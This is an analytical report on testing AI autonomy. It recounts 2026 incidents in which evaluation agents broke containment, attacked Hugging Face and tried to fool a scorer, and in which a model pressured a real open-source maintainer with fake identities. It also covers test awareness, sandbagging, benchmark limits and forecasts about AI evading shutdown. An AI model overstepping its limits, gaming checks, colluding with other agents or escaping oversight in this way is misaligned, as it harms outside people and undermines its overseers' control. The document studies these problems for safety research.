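In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks.

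Agents stuck on those tasks found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, eleven days after the agents set up the message board they used to coordinate the attack. OpenAI reports that the events did not affect its customers' data.

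Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

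The agents were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they were trying to find out how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, and the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

The incident also shows a gap in the usual tests of autonomy, which give one agent one task. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a long time. A time horizon measured on separate agents may therefore underestimate what many copies can do when they are in contact with each other.

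### An attack on a real software project

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with one of its own tests. Agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, both common practice in such tests at the time.

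AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

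Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five. A mistake in the set-up may partly explain this. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But Mythos 5 also went beyond the rules in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

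### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI wanted to know whether this belief explained its behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the agent submitted its code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so nothing it did could reach the internet. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the situation.

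After about four additions of evidence, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone. These results strongly support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about questionnaires, at least for cybersecurity tasks.

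Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. They identified 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the project's file for AI coding assistants as evidence, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

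The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
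| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while OpenAI's became more likely to attack with each release. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical. Its zero is much less reassuring than Claude Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack.

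### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Some news reports used the word "rogue". For instance, Dunton (2026) opens *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* by describing the Anthropic and OpenAI models as going rogue. To many readers, the word suggests software that has turned against its operators for its own purposes.

The argument against the word is that the agents were doing what people had set them to do. AISI itself concluded that Mythos 5 acted to solve its assigned challenge, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes its models' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task in four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration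 error had left it open.

On this view, responsibility lies with the people who told software to break into systems, turned off its filters and left it a way out of the test environment. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) assigned responsibility this way, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The obvious remedy is better containment. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

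Others answer that an agent can do harm independently without having any goal of its own. Nobody told Mythos 5 to invent people and use them to pressure a stranger. It was only trying to pass a test, but knowing that would not have helped the maintainer it pressured. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" because the agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The "rogue deployments" that METR looked for inside AI companies are defined by a lack of human knowledge or permission, whatever the agent's motive.

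Poor containment explains some of the incidents better than others. AISI chose to allow internet access, and Anthropic's agents had it by mistake. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have access but got it by defeating the controls. Stronger controls might have stopped them, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that security measures alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

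The assigned goal doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior at Hugging Face either. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that better ways of cheating would be useful to everyone and partly to a general inclination to help fellow agents. Helping the group may have begun as a sub-goal, but it no longer served the task OpenAI had assigned when an agent gave up its own chance of success. To tell whether helping was still a sub-goal or had become a goal in itself, researchers would need to make controlled changes like those used to detect goals in simpler settings.

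It is therefore fair to call the agents "rogue" in the sense that they acted without permission, but there is little evidence that they had rebelled. An assessor can avoid the ambiguity by recording separately who set the goal and whether anyone had authorised the methods. In the AISI attack, the testers set the goal, but no one had authorised the methods.

### When a model suspects a test

Newer Anthropic models attacked less in AISI's simulations, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

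A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Let m be the share of runs in which a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and s the share of runs in which it does suspect one. If suspicion always prevents misbehaviour, then:

**observed rate = (1 − s) × m**

Suppose that an old model and a new one both misbehave in 20% of the runs where they don't suspect a test, and never misbehave where they do. The old model suspects a test in 5% of test runs, so it misbehaves in 19% of all test runs. The new one suspects a test in 95% of test runs, so it misbehaves in only 1%. The new model looks nineteen times safer, but if it suspected a test in just 1% of real jobs, it would misbehave in 19.8% of them. These numbers are invented, and suspicion probably reduces misbehavior less in real models. But an assessor who sees only the test results can't tell whether a new model misbehaves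 less when it doesn't suspect a test or suspects tests more often.

Reading the model's reasoning gives only a rough estimate of s. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned testing its alignment, meaning whether it would act as intended. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have already suspected this without writing it down.

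A simulation could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack when it expects no real victims. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if the victims were imaginary, and in the real incidents models also wrongly decided that they were in a simulation. OpenAI has reported signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

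AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence that better training helped. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model did less biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI says it can't confidently credit training when the models' awareness of being tested has risen so much. Both causes could be at work, and Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

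Results also depend on the design of the test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one of its own incidents, where the only solution was outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Those last two models attacked in at most 1% of AISI's simulations. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both figures are valid, but neither measures the models' general rate of misbehaviour.

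Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Serious cases seem to be rare, since Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from its own testing and training, and found nothing as bad as the four incidents. But tests that cover past incidents may still miss future ones, and AISI considers finding out whether a model will misbehave a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

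### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Among its reasons were that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might be aware of tests more often than it believed.

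METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July 2026, but mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

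The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not investigate for themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

How long the reassurance lasts depends on METR's reason for agreeing. A model that is safe because it reliably respects limits may remain safe as it becomes more capable, but if it is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, each improvement makes the old assessment less relevant. Capability tests help track these improvements, although a model that recognizes it is being tested could distort these results too by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

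In November METR published a second review, this time of the section on automated AI research, using extensive private data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

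## Could any set of tasks measure general autonomy?

Better tests could narrow the gap between scores and behaviour in real use, but there are reasons to think that no set of tasks could measure general autonomy as a whole. Some of these reasons concern what a test has to leave out, and others concern how testers combine many results into one number.

### Testers choose the goal

To score a task, testers have to decide in advance what counts as success, which means they choose the agent's goal. An agent that spent its allotted hour on a project of its own would fail. Without an assigned task, testers could still describe what the agent did, as Szeider did with agents left alone, but they would have no standard of success to score it against.

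Defenders of task batteries can reply that many dangers don't require an agent to have its own goals. In METR's protocol, for example, a thief who has stolen a model could realistically assign it a goal. This reply works for misuse but not for rogue deployments. Two agents could score identically on every task, yet one might stop when its job was done while the other went on to copy itself to another server. A battery can therefore measure unaided task completion, but an assessor who counts self-directed goals as part of autonomy needs other evidence.

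### Safe tests leave out part of the danger

The phishing task in the 2023 pilot by Kinniment and colleagues targeted a real university student who had agreed to take part, and overseers were to answer any emails in the student's place. This protected the student, but the test couldn't show how someone who wasn't expecting the email would react, or whether the university would shut down the fake login page. METR's protocol lists legal and ethical restrictions, and the amount of human supervision that tests require, among the reasons realistic tasks are hard to make.

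A real absence of oversight may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Testers need a record of what the agent did, so it is never fully unobserved, and it may behave differently if it suspects this.

Testers can simulate opposition by having people play a suspicious bank or a hostile security team. Pilots similarly practise engine failures in simulators, and the practice is useful even though nobody can die. Tests without opposition can also help show what an agent can't do, because opposition usually makes a task harder. If an agent can't run a phishing campaign when nobody is trying to stop it, it probably can't run one against a university that defends itself.

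This works well for failures but not for successes. A safe setting can also make a task harder. In one run of the pilot, the overseer ended a browsing session when the agent met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. An agent operating outside the test with some money might have paid a person to solve it. Before testers treat a failure as reassuring, they have to check that the obstacle would also have stopped the agent outside the test.

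Testers could make tests more realistic by removing protections, but AISI's AI agents attacked a real software project after AISI left them connected to the internet.

### Can a finite set of tasks cover "general"?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities to a museum in the children's book that inspired the paper's title. The museum, which the Muppet Grover visits, is supposed to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that these benchmarks have the same problem because any benchmark is finite, specific and tied to a context.

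Raji and colleagues' two main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then selected from them partly on practical grounds such as licensing. They did not base the choice on a theory of what language understanding consists of. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger benchmark would solve the problem. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) also argues that no set of problems with known answers is enough to demonstrate generality.

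Autonomy batteries don't cover every kind of work. Most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same model might have a horizon of minutes in one kind of work and weeks in another.

A pollster, however, can estimate how a country will vote without interviewing everyone. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, apply this idea to AI. They define a model's generality as its average performance across a whole population of tasks:

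**generality = E[ f(t) ], where t is drawn from Q**

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how likely each task is to come up. Testers can estimate the average score from a sample of tasks, without assuming a permanent list of important tasks or a hidden trait behind the scores. Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on n tasks instead of one reduces the possible error in predicting performance on new, related tasks by a factor of about √n.

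Pollsters can sample from a fairly good list of voters, but nobody has a list of all the situations in which an agent might act, or knows how often each will occur. An average score across situations also gives little weight to rare ones, which matter most to someone worried about catastrophes. Suppose one situation in every 1,000 gave an agent the chance to cause a disaster. A random sample of 228 tasks, the size of METR's expanded suite, would miss all such situations about 80% of the time.

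The coverage objection is therefore strong against a claim to measure autonomy "in general" but much weaker against a claim about a stated population of tasks, such as software jobs that a freelancer could do from written instructions.

### Ruling out and ruling in

The 2023 pilot was meant to identify agents that were not capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), so its tasks didn't need to cover every ability that ARA requires. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought were easier than ARA, and they were fairly confident that an agent capable of ARA in messy real conditions could do most or all of them. An agent that failed many of the tasks was therefore probably incapable of ARA, but passing them didn't show that an agent was capable of it.

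Failing the battery is stronger evidence against ARA capability than passing is for it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new agent is capable of ARA. The agent would pass the battery 95% of the time if it were capable and 60% of the time if it weren't. A pass would raise the assessor's estimate to about 15%, while a fail would lower it to about 1.4%.

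| Result | Chance that the agent is capable of ARA |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% |
| The agent fails | 1.4% |
| The agent passes | 15% |

Failing the test greatly reduces the assessor's concern, while passing increases it only a little. Now suppose that agents incapable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) improve until they pass 95% of the time, as often as capable agents do. The chance that an agent is capable of ARA then stays at 10% whether it passes or fails, so the assessor learns nothing from the test.

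Many of METR's newer tasks have also become too easy as models have improved. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a member of METR's staff, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on over 80% of METR's time-horizon suite. Harder tasks are expensive to add. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. Harder tasks also take time to build, and models can improve in the meantime. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR employee says that MirrorCode, a set of long tasks that METR made with Epoch AI, seems to have become partly too easy while it was still in development.

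The personal post predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. More spending could delay this but probably not prevent it. Harder tasks are also closer to the dangerous activity itself, so an agent that fails them may be only slightly less capable than a dangerous one. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that their results gave little assurance about models trained with, for example, 100 times as much effective computing power, unless developers also tested those models partway through training.

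### Averages, products and weakest links

Even with a perfect set of tasks, testers would have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a plan requires four abilities, and an agent's success rates on them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Rule | Result | When it suits a threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | The tasks sample one broad ability, or harm grows with the amount of work completed |
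| Weakest score | 0.10 | The plan can go no further than the weakest ability allows |
| Product | 0.07 | The agent must succeed at all four in one attempt, and the four chances are independent |
| At least one success | 0.999 | Any one of the four is enough, and the chances are independent |

Someone planning to flood a website with fake reviews might care about the average score, because an agent that completes 70% of the reviews has done a lot of damage. The probability of replication is closer to the product of the scores, since an agent that earns money and rents a server but can't install its model hasn't replicated. If the four chances of success aren't independent, the probability of completing the whole plan could be anything from 0 to 0.1, the weakest score. That upper limit holds as long as the agent gets only one attempt and no help.

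Both conditions can fail. An agent with a 10% chance of passing an identity check has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts, if nobody blocks it. It could also pay a person to do the check. Its weak score on identity checks would then matter only if it also lacked money or couldn't persuade anyone to help.

METR used averages partly because most of its tasks were routine, and an agent would need to do them reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that succeeds at such tasks only 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing a plan that links dozens of them, so METR saw no reason to treat an occasional success as dangerous. It would have scored a task such as building a biological weapon differently, because a single success among many attempts could be enough. For those tasks, METR suggested giving the agent perhaps ten times the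 budget and letting it decide how to divide this among attempts.

This is a good reason to average repeated runs of one routine task, but a weaker reason to average across different tasks, because doing badly at one step can make a plan that links many tasks fail. An agent that scored 0.7 on all four abilities would have the same average as the agent in the example, but a 24% chance of completing the plan instead of 7%. METR also argued that an average is less noisy than the highest score, which a single memorised task could inflate. But an average across tasks is a good guide to whether agents can complete a long plan only when they are about equally good at each step.

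Dhar and colleagues object to averages for a similar reason. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They recommend plotting success against difficulty and propose a second measure of generality, which is higher when a model's successes are less spread out along the difficulty scale. But this measure can give a less capable model a higher score. By their formula, a model that completed every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would score about 3.5, while one that completed everything up to difficulty 10 would score about 0.1. An assessor who used the measure would therefore also need to know how difficult a task each model could do.

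### A ten-part index

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines ten scores, each from 0 to 1, into one index. (The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use.) The ten are autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of beliefs, and economic output for the money spent. The index is a weighted geometric mean:

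**index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)**

Each x is a score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Self-revision, which means improving without human labels, has a weight of 1.5, physical action has 0.5, and the other eight have 1 each. Because the index multiplies the scores, one very low score reduces it much more than it would reduce an ordinary average.

The weights can determine which agent ranks higher. They do, for example, when one agent scores 0.9 on everything except self-revision, where it scores 0.1, and another scores 0.7 on everything.

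| Weights | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Chojecki's | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Chojecki presents the weights as defaults. The framework is largely about self-improvement, which explains why self-revision gets extra weight but not why the figure is 1.5 rather than 1.2 or 3. Chojecki says the version for software agents divides the 0.5 from physical action equally among planning, memory and tool use, but the listed weights add 0.25 to each, or 0.75 in total. Testers could justify one set of weights over another by fitting them to a specific outcome, such as how many hours of human help an agent needs, or by using a threat model to show that one ability matters more than another for a particular harm.

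Chojecki's index becomes zero if any of its scores is zero. The two lowest levels both set self-revision at zero, so a simple script and a capable agent that never modifies itself would both have an index of zero. The autonomy score counts the actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a limit, so an agent that repeated a failing command for hours could get full marks.

Chojecki doesn't rely on the index alone to assign levels. An agent must also meet a separate minimum on most of the ten scores and pass other tests, such as maintaining its performance for a week without human repairs. These requirements prevent strength in one area from hiding weakness in another, but they do so by using the ten scores separately, so the combined index adds little.

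### The case for a battery

METR knew about many of these problems in 2024 but still built a battery of tasks, mainly because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be "quite general", at least across computer tasks that mostly involve language. If so, a model capable of serious harm would also do well on ordinary tasks, and a battery could give warning even if it left out the harmful activity. This reasoning can hold even if autonomy isn't a single trait, as long as dangerous abilities don't appear long before ordinary ones.

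Benchmark scores share a large common factor, which gives some support to the idea that a battery of tasks in one field can indicate a model's ability in others. But METR expects ability to differ between fields, so a model might become dangerous in one field while remaining unimpressive in the field that the battery tests.

METR admitted that its set of tasks would miss some dangerous systems, such as a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but had poor computer skills, or one that knew nothing about software engineering but was very good at everything else. METR wanted others to develop tests for these cases.

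A battery also lets a developer commit to a standard before it knows the results. A developer that chooses its tests after training a model can choose ones that make the model look safe. METR warned that developers might face intense pressure to do this if they had to replace their tests after a model crossed a threshold. A flawed measure fixed in advance may therefore restrain a developer more than a better one chosen afterwards. But agents now outgrow tests so quickly that developers have to keep replacing them. METR said in 2024 that a developer should often respond to a worrying score by pausing, building better tests, and letting independent experts examine them.

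The battery can also show a trend, which may be useful even when individual scores are unreliable. Even if METR's horizons were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the date at which a model reaches a given horizon would shift by only about four months at the current rate of doubling. METR has also found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, although the horizons differ. But the doubling time might also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

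### Alternatives to a single score

An assessor who doesn't trust one number has several other options. The table compares three of them with a battery.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One battery score | Easy to fix in advance and follow over time | Can hide an important strength or weakness |
| A profile of separate scores | Shows uneven abilities | Needs many more tasks, and someone still has to decide what the profile means |
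| Tests for one threat model | Results relate directly to a specific harm | Can miss threats that nobody has described |
| Open-ended assessment by experts | Can reveal problems that nobody planned to test for | Slow, hard to repeat and dependent on the choice of experts |

METR hoped to move from a single score to a profile, with separate levels for abilities such as social engineering (manipulating people) and software development. This would require a larger and more varied set of tasks, and a way to decide how much each task shows about each ability. Separate scores may also need separate standards. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom might want at least 99%. Similarly, an assessor might accept an agent that writes working software 80% of the time but not one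 that evades monitoring 40% of the time.

Tests for specific threats partly avoid the coverage problem because they aren't meant to be general. Raji and colleagues recommend narrow tests like these, along with close study of a system's errors. Anthropic already organises its risk assessments by threat. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, its August 2026 report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. But the results can only be as good as the threat models. A test built around one stolen model working alone would not have shown what hundreds of agents could do together at OpenAI.

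Experts can assess work that no program can score, such as the AI-designed evaluations in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor calling the move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change. But such assessments often depend on very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines Anthropic's evidence on chemical and biological risks, notes that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on how much the models could help with chemical weapons.

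Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so expert opinion had to replace the test battery. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

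METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It relied on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such evidence can correct a mistaken assessment, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release the model.

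## How do definitions decide disputes over forecasts and safety thresholds?

People who disagree about the danger of AI often hope a test result will settle the matter. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such results by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

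The institute's March 2024 report on the project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, divides the participants into two groups of eleven. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned group's members were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

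The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, but their estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk.

### A forecast about METR

The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question came first for only seven.

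| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a "yes" by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Range of answers | 0.0001% to 25% | 3% to 60% |
| Median risk of catastrophe after a "yes" | 1% | 25% |
| Median risk of catastrophe after a "no" | 0.10% | 22.8% |

The figures after a "yes" are rough. An appendix to the report gives a different median change, from 0.1% to 0.25% for sceptics and from 22.9% to 30.5% for the concerned group.

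Even the best crux question would resolve little of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic, "Blake", who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, "Yael", who put it at 22.9%. If the answer were "yes", Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, widening the gap. If it were "no", Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both thought "no" was more likely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by about one percentage point. Most of that convergence would come from concerned people becoming less worried because the event in question had not happened.

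A "yes" would move participants' estimates in different directions. Kim, a sceptic, took it as evidence about what AI could do and would go from 0.02% to 5%, because a single mistake might release an AI "virus" that nobody could track down. Ume, one of the most worried participants, also took it as evidence about whether the model was aligned, and would go from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned model clever enough to do all three things would probably also be clever enough to hide this from testers, so a model that openly demonstrated them would probably be aligned.

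### What counts as evading shutdown?

The question's detailed rules required models to be able to "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" outside a controlled environment. After the report came out, one reader pointed out that this could mean two very different things. An agent might keep copies of itself with several cloud companies, paying each by a different method, so that the others could replace any copy that went down. Or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters and run itself across them. The reader thought the second would be much harder than the rest of the question, and that people would need a team of engineers to do it.

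Suppose two forecasters agree that agents have a 30% chance of managing the paid copies by 2030 and a 1% chance of managing the break-ins. If each has a different version in mind, one will answer 30% and the other 1%. They will seem to disagree sharply about the future of AI, even though they agree on both probabilities.

Some participants had noticed the problem. Wesley, from the concerned group, wrote that their forecast "varies massively" with what would count as resisting shutdown. Zoe, also in that group, thought a "yes" unlikely because cloud companies' records would help investigators trace every copy, so the agent would have to find other hardware, perhaps by hacking into it. Among the sceptics, Ash could imagine models meeting the conditions in an underwhelming way, and James worried that a model might have all three abilities "only barely".

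These comments show that wording explains some of the spread within each group, but not that it explains the gap between the groups. Zoe, a concerned participant, gave a lower forecast because of a strict reading, and some sceptics gave higher forecasts because of loose readings. Both effects narrowed the gap, so it might have grown if everyone had adopted one reading.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people who hear that an AI "resisted being shut down" may fill in the details from what they already believe. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system holding out against a government, while someone who doesn't may imagine a minor lab result that technically fits the description. They would then report very different changes in their estimates, even if they would react the same way to the same actual event.

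The question also left out whether the AI would do any of this unprompted. Participants had first answered a ten-minute version, which the organisers labelled "Evidence of misalignment", although it covered only capability. Blake said that testers might get a model to behave in these ways under pressure, but that Blake's own forecast would be "far, far lower" if the question required a model to do so unprompted in the wild. Testers could therefore demonstrate the capability without changing Blake's view of AI's propensities.

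The forecasters could find out how much of their dispute is verbal by no longer using the disputed phrase and seeing which disagreements disappear. They could replace "evade deactivation" with two questions, one about paid copies and one about break-ins, each specifying whether a human had told the agent to do it.

Some disagreement would almost certainly remain, because the groups also disagreed about outcomes that are much easier to define. One question asked whether there would be a year up to 2070 in which the world economy produced at least 15% more than in any earlier year. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and the highest answer from a sceptic was below the lowest from the concerned group.

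Definitions still affected how people interpreted that growth. The rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella, a concerned participant, reasoned that growth this fast would therefore mean people had learned to control very powerful AI, and put the risk of catastrophe at only 1% if such growth happened. Vincent, from the same group, treated the growth as a sign that very powerful AI existed and put the risk at 60%.

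METR considered small, fragile rogue deployments plausible in 2026, but whether they count as evasion depends on how a forecaster defines "evade". A forecaster who required only a temporary escape from supervision might count them as partial success, but one who required an agent to survive a determined search would not. Under either definition, METR's finding does not directly answer the original question, because it covered agents inside companies rather than in the wild.

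METR later worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a narrower subject, the effects of AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. Its premise was that even when people have measurements of AI's ability to do this, they disagree about what those measurements imply.

### Is replication a danger or a yardstick?

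A debate in the spring of 2024 was about what the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) was for. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, treated ARA as a danger in its own right. If a processor costs $1 an hour to rent, an agent that reliably earns more than that can pay for itself and save up for a second copy, which can do the same. The number of copies might level off, but by then they could be as hard to eradicate as an endemic virus.

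Segerie distinguished between agents that can only replicate and those that can also adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown. Early replicators might be crude and easy to stop. Segerie gave a 60% chance that agents with full adaptation would set off an irreversible process ending in a gradual loss of control, because the copies best at preserving themselves would tend to survive. Segerie proposed an international treaty against the spread of such systems.

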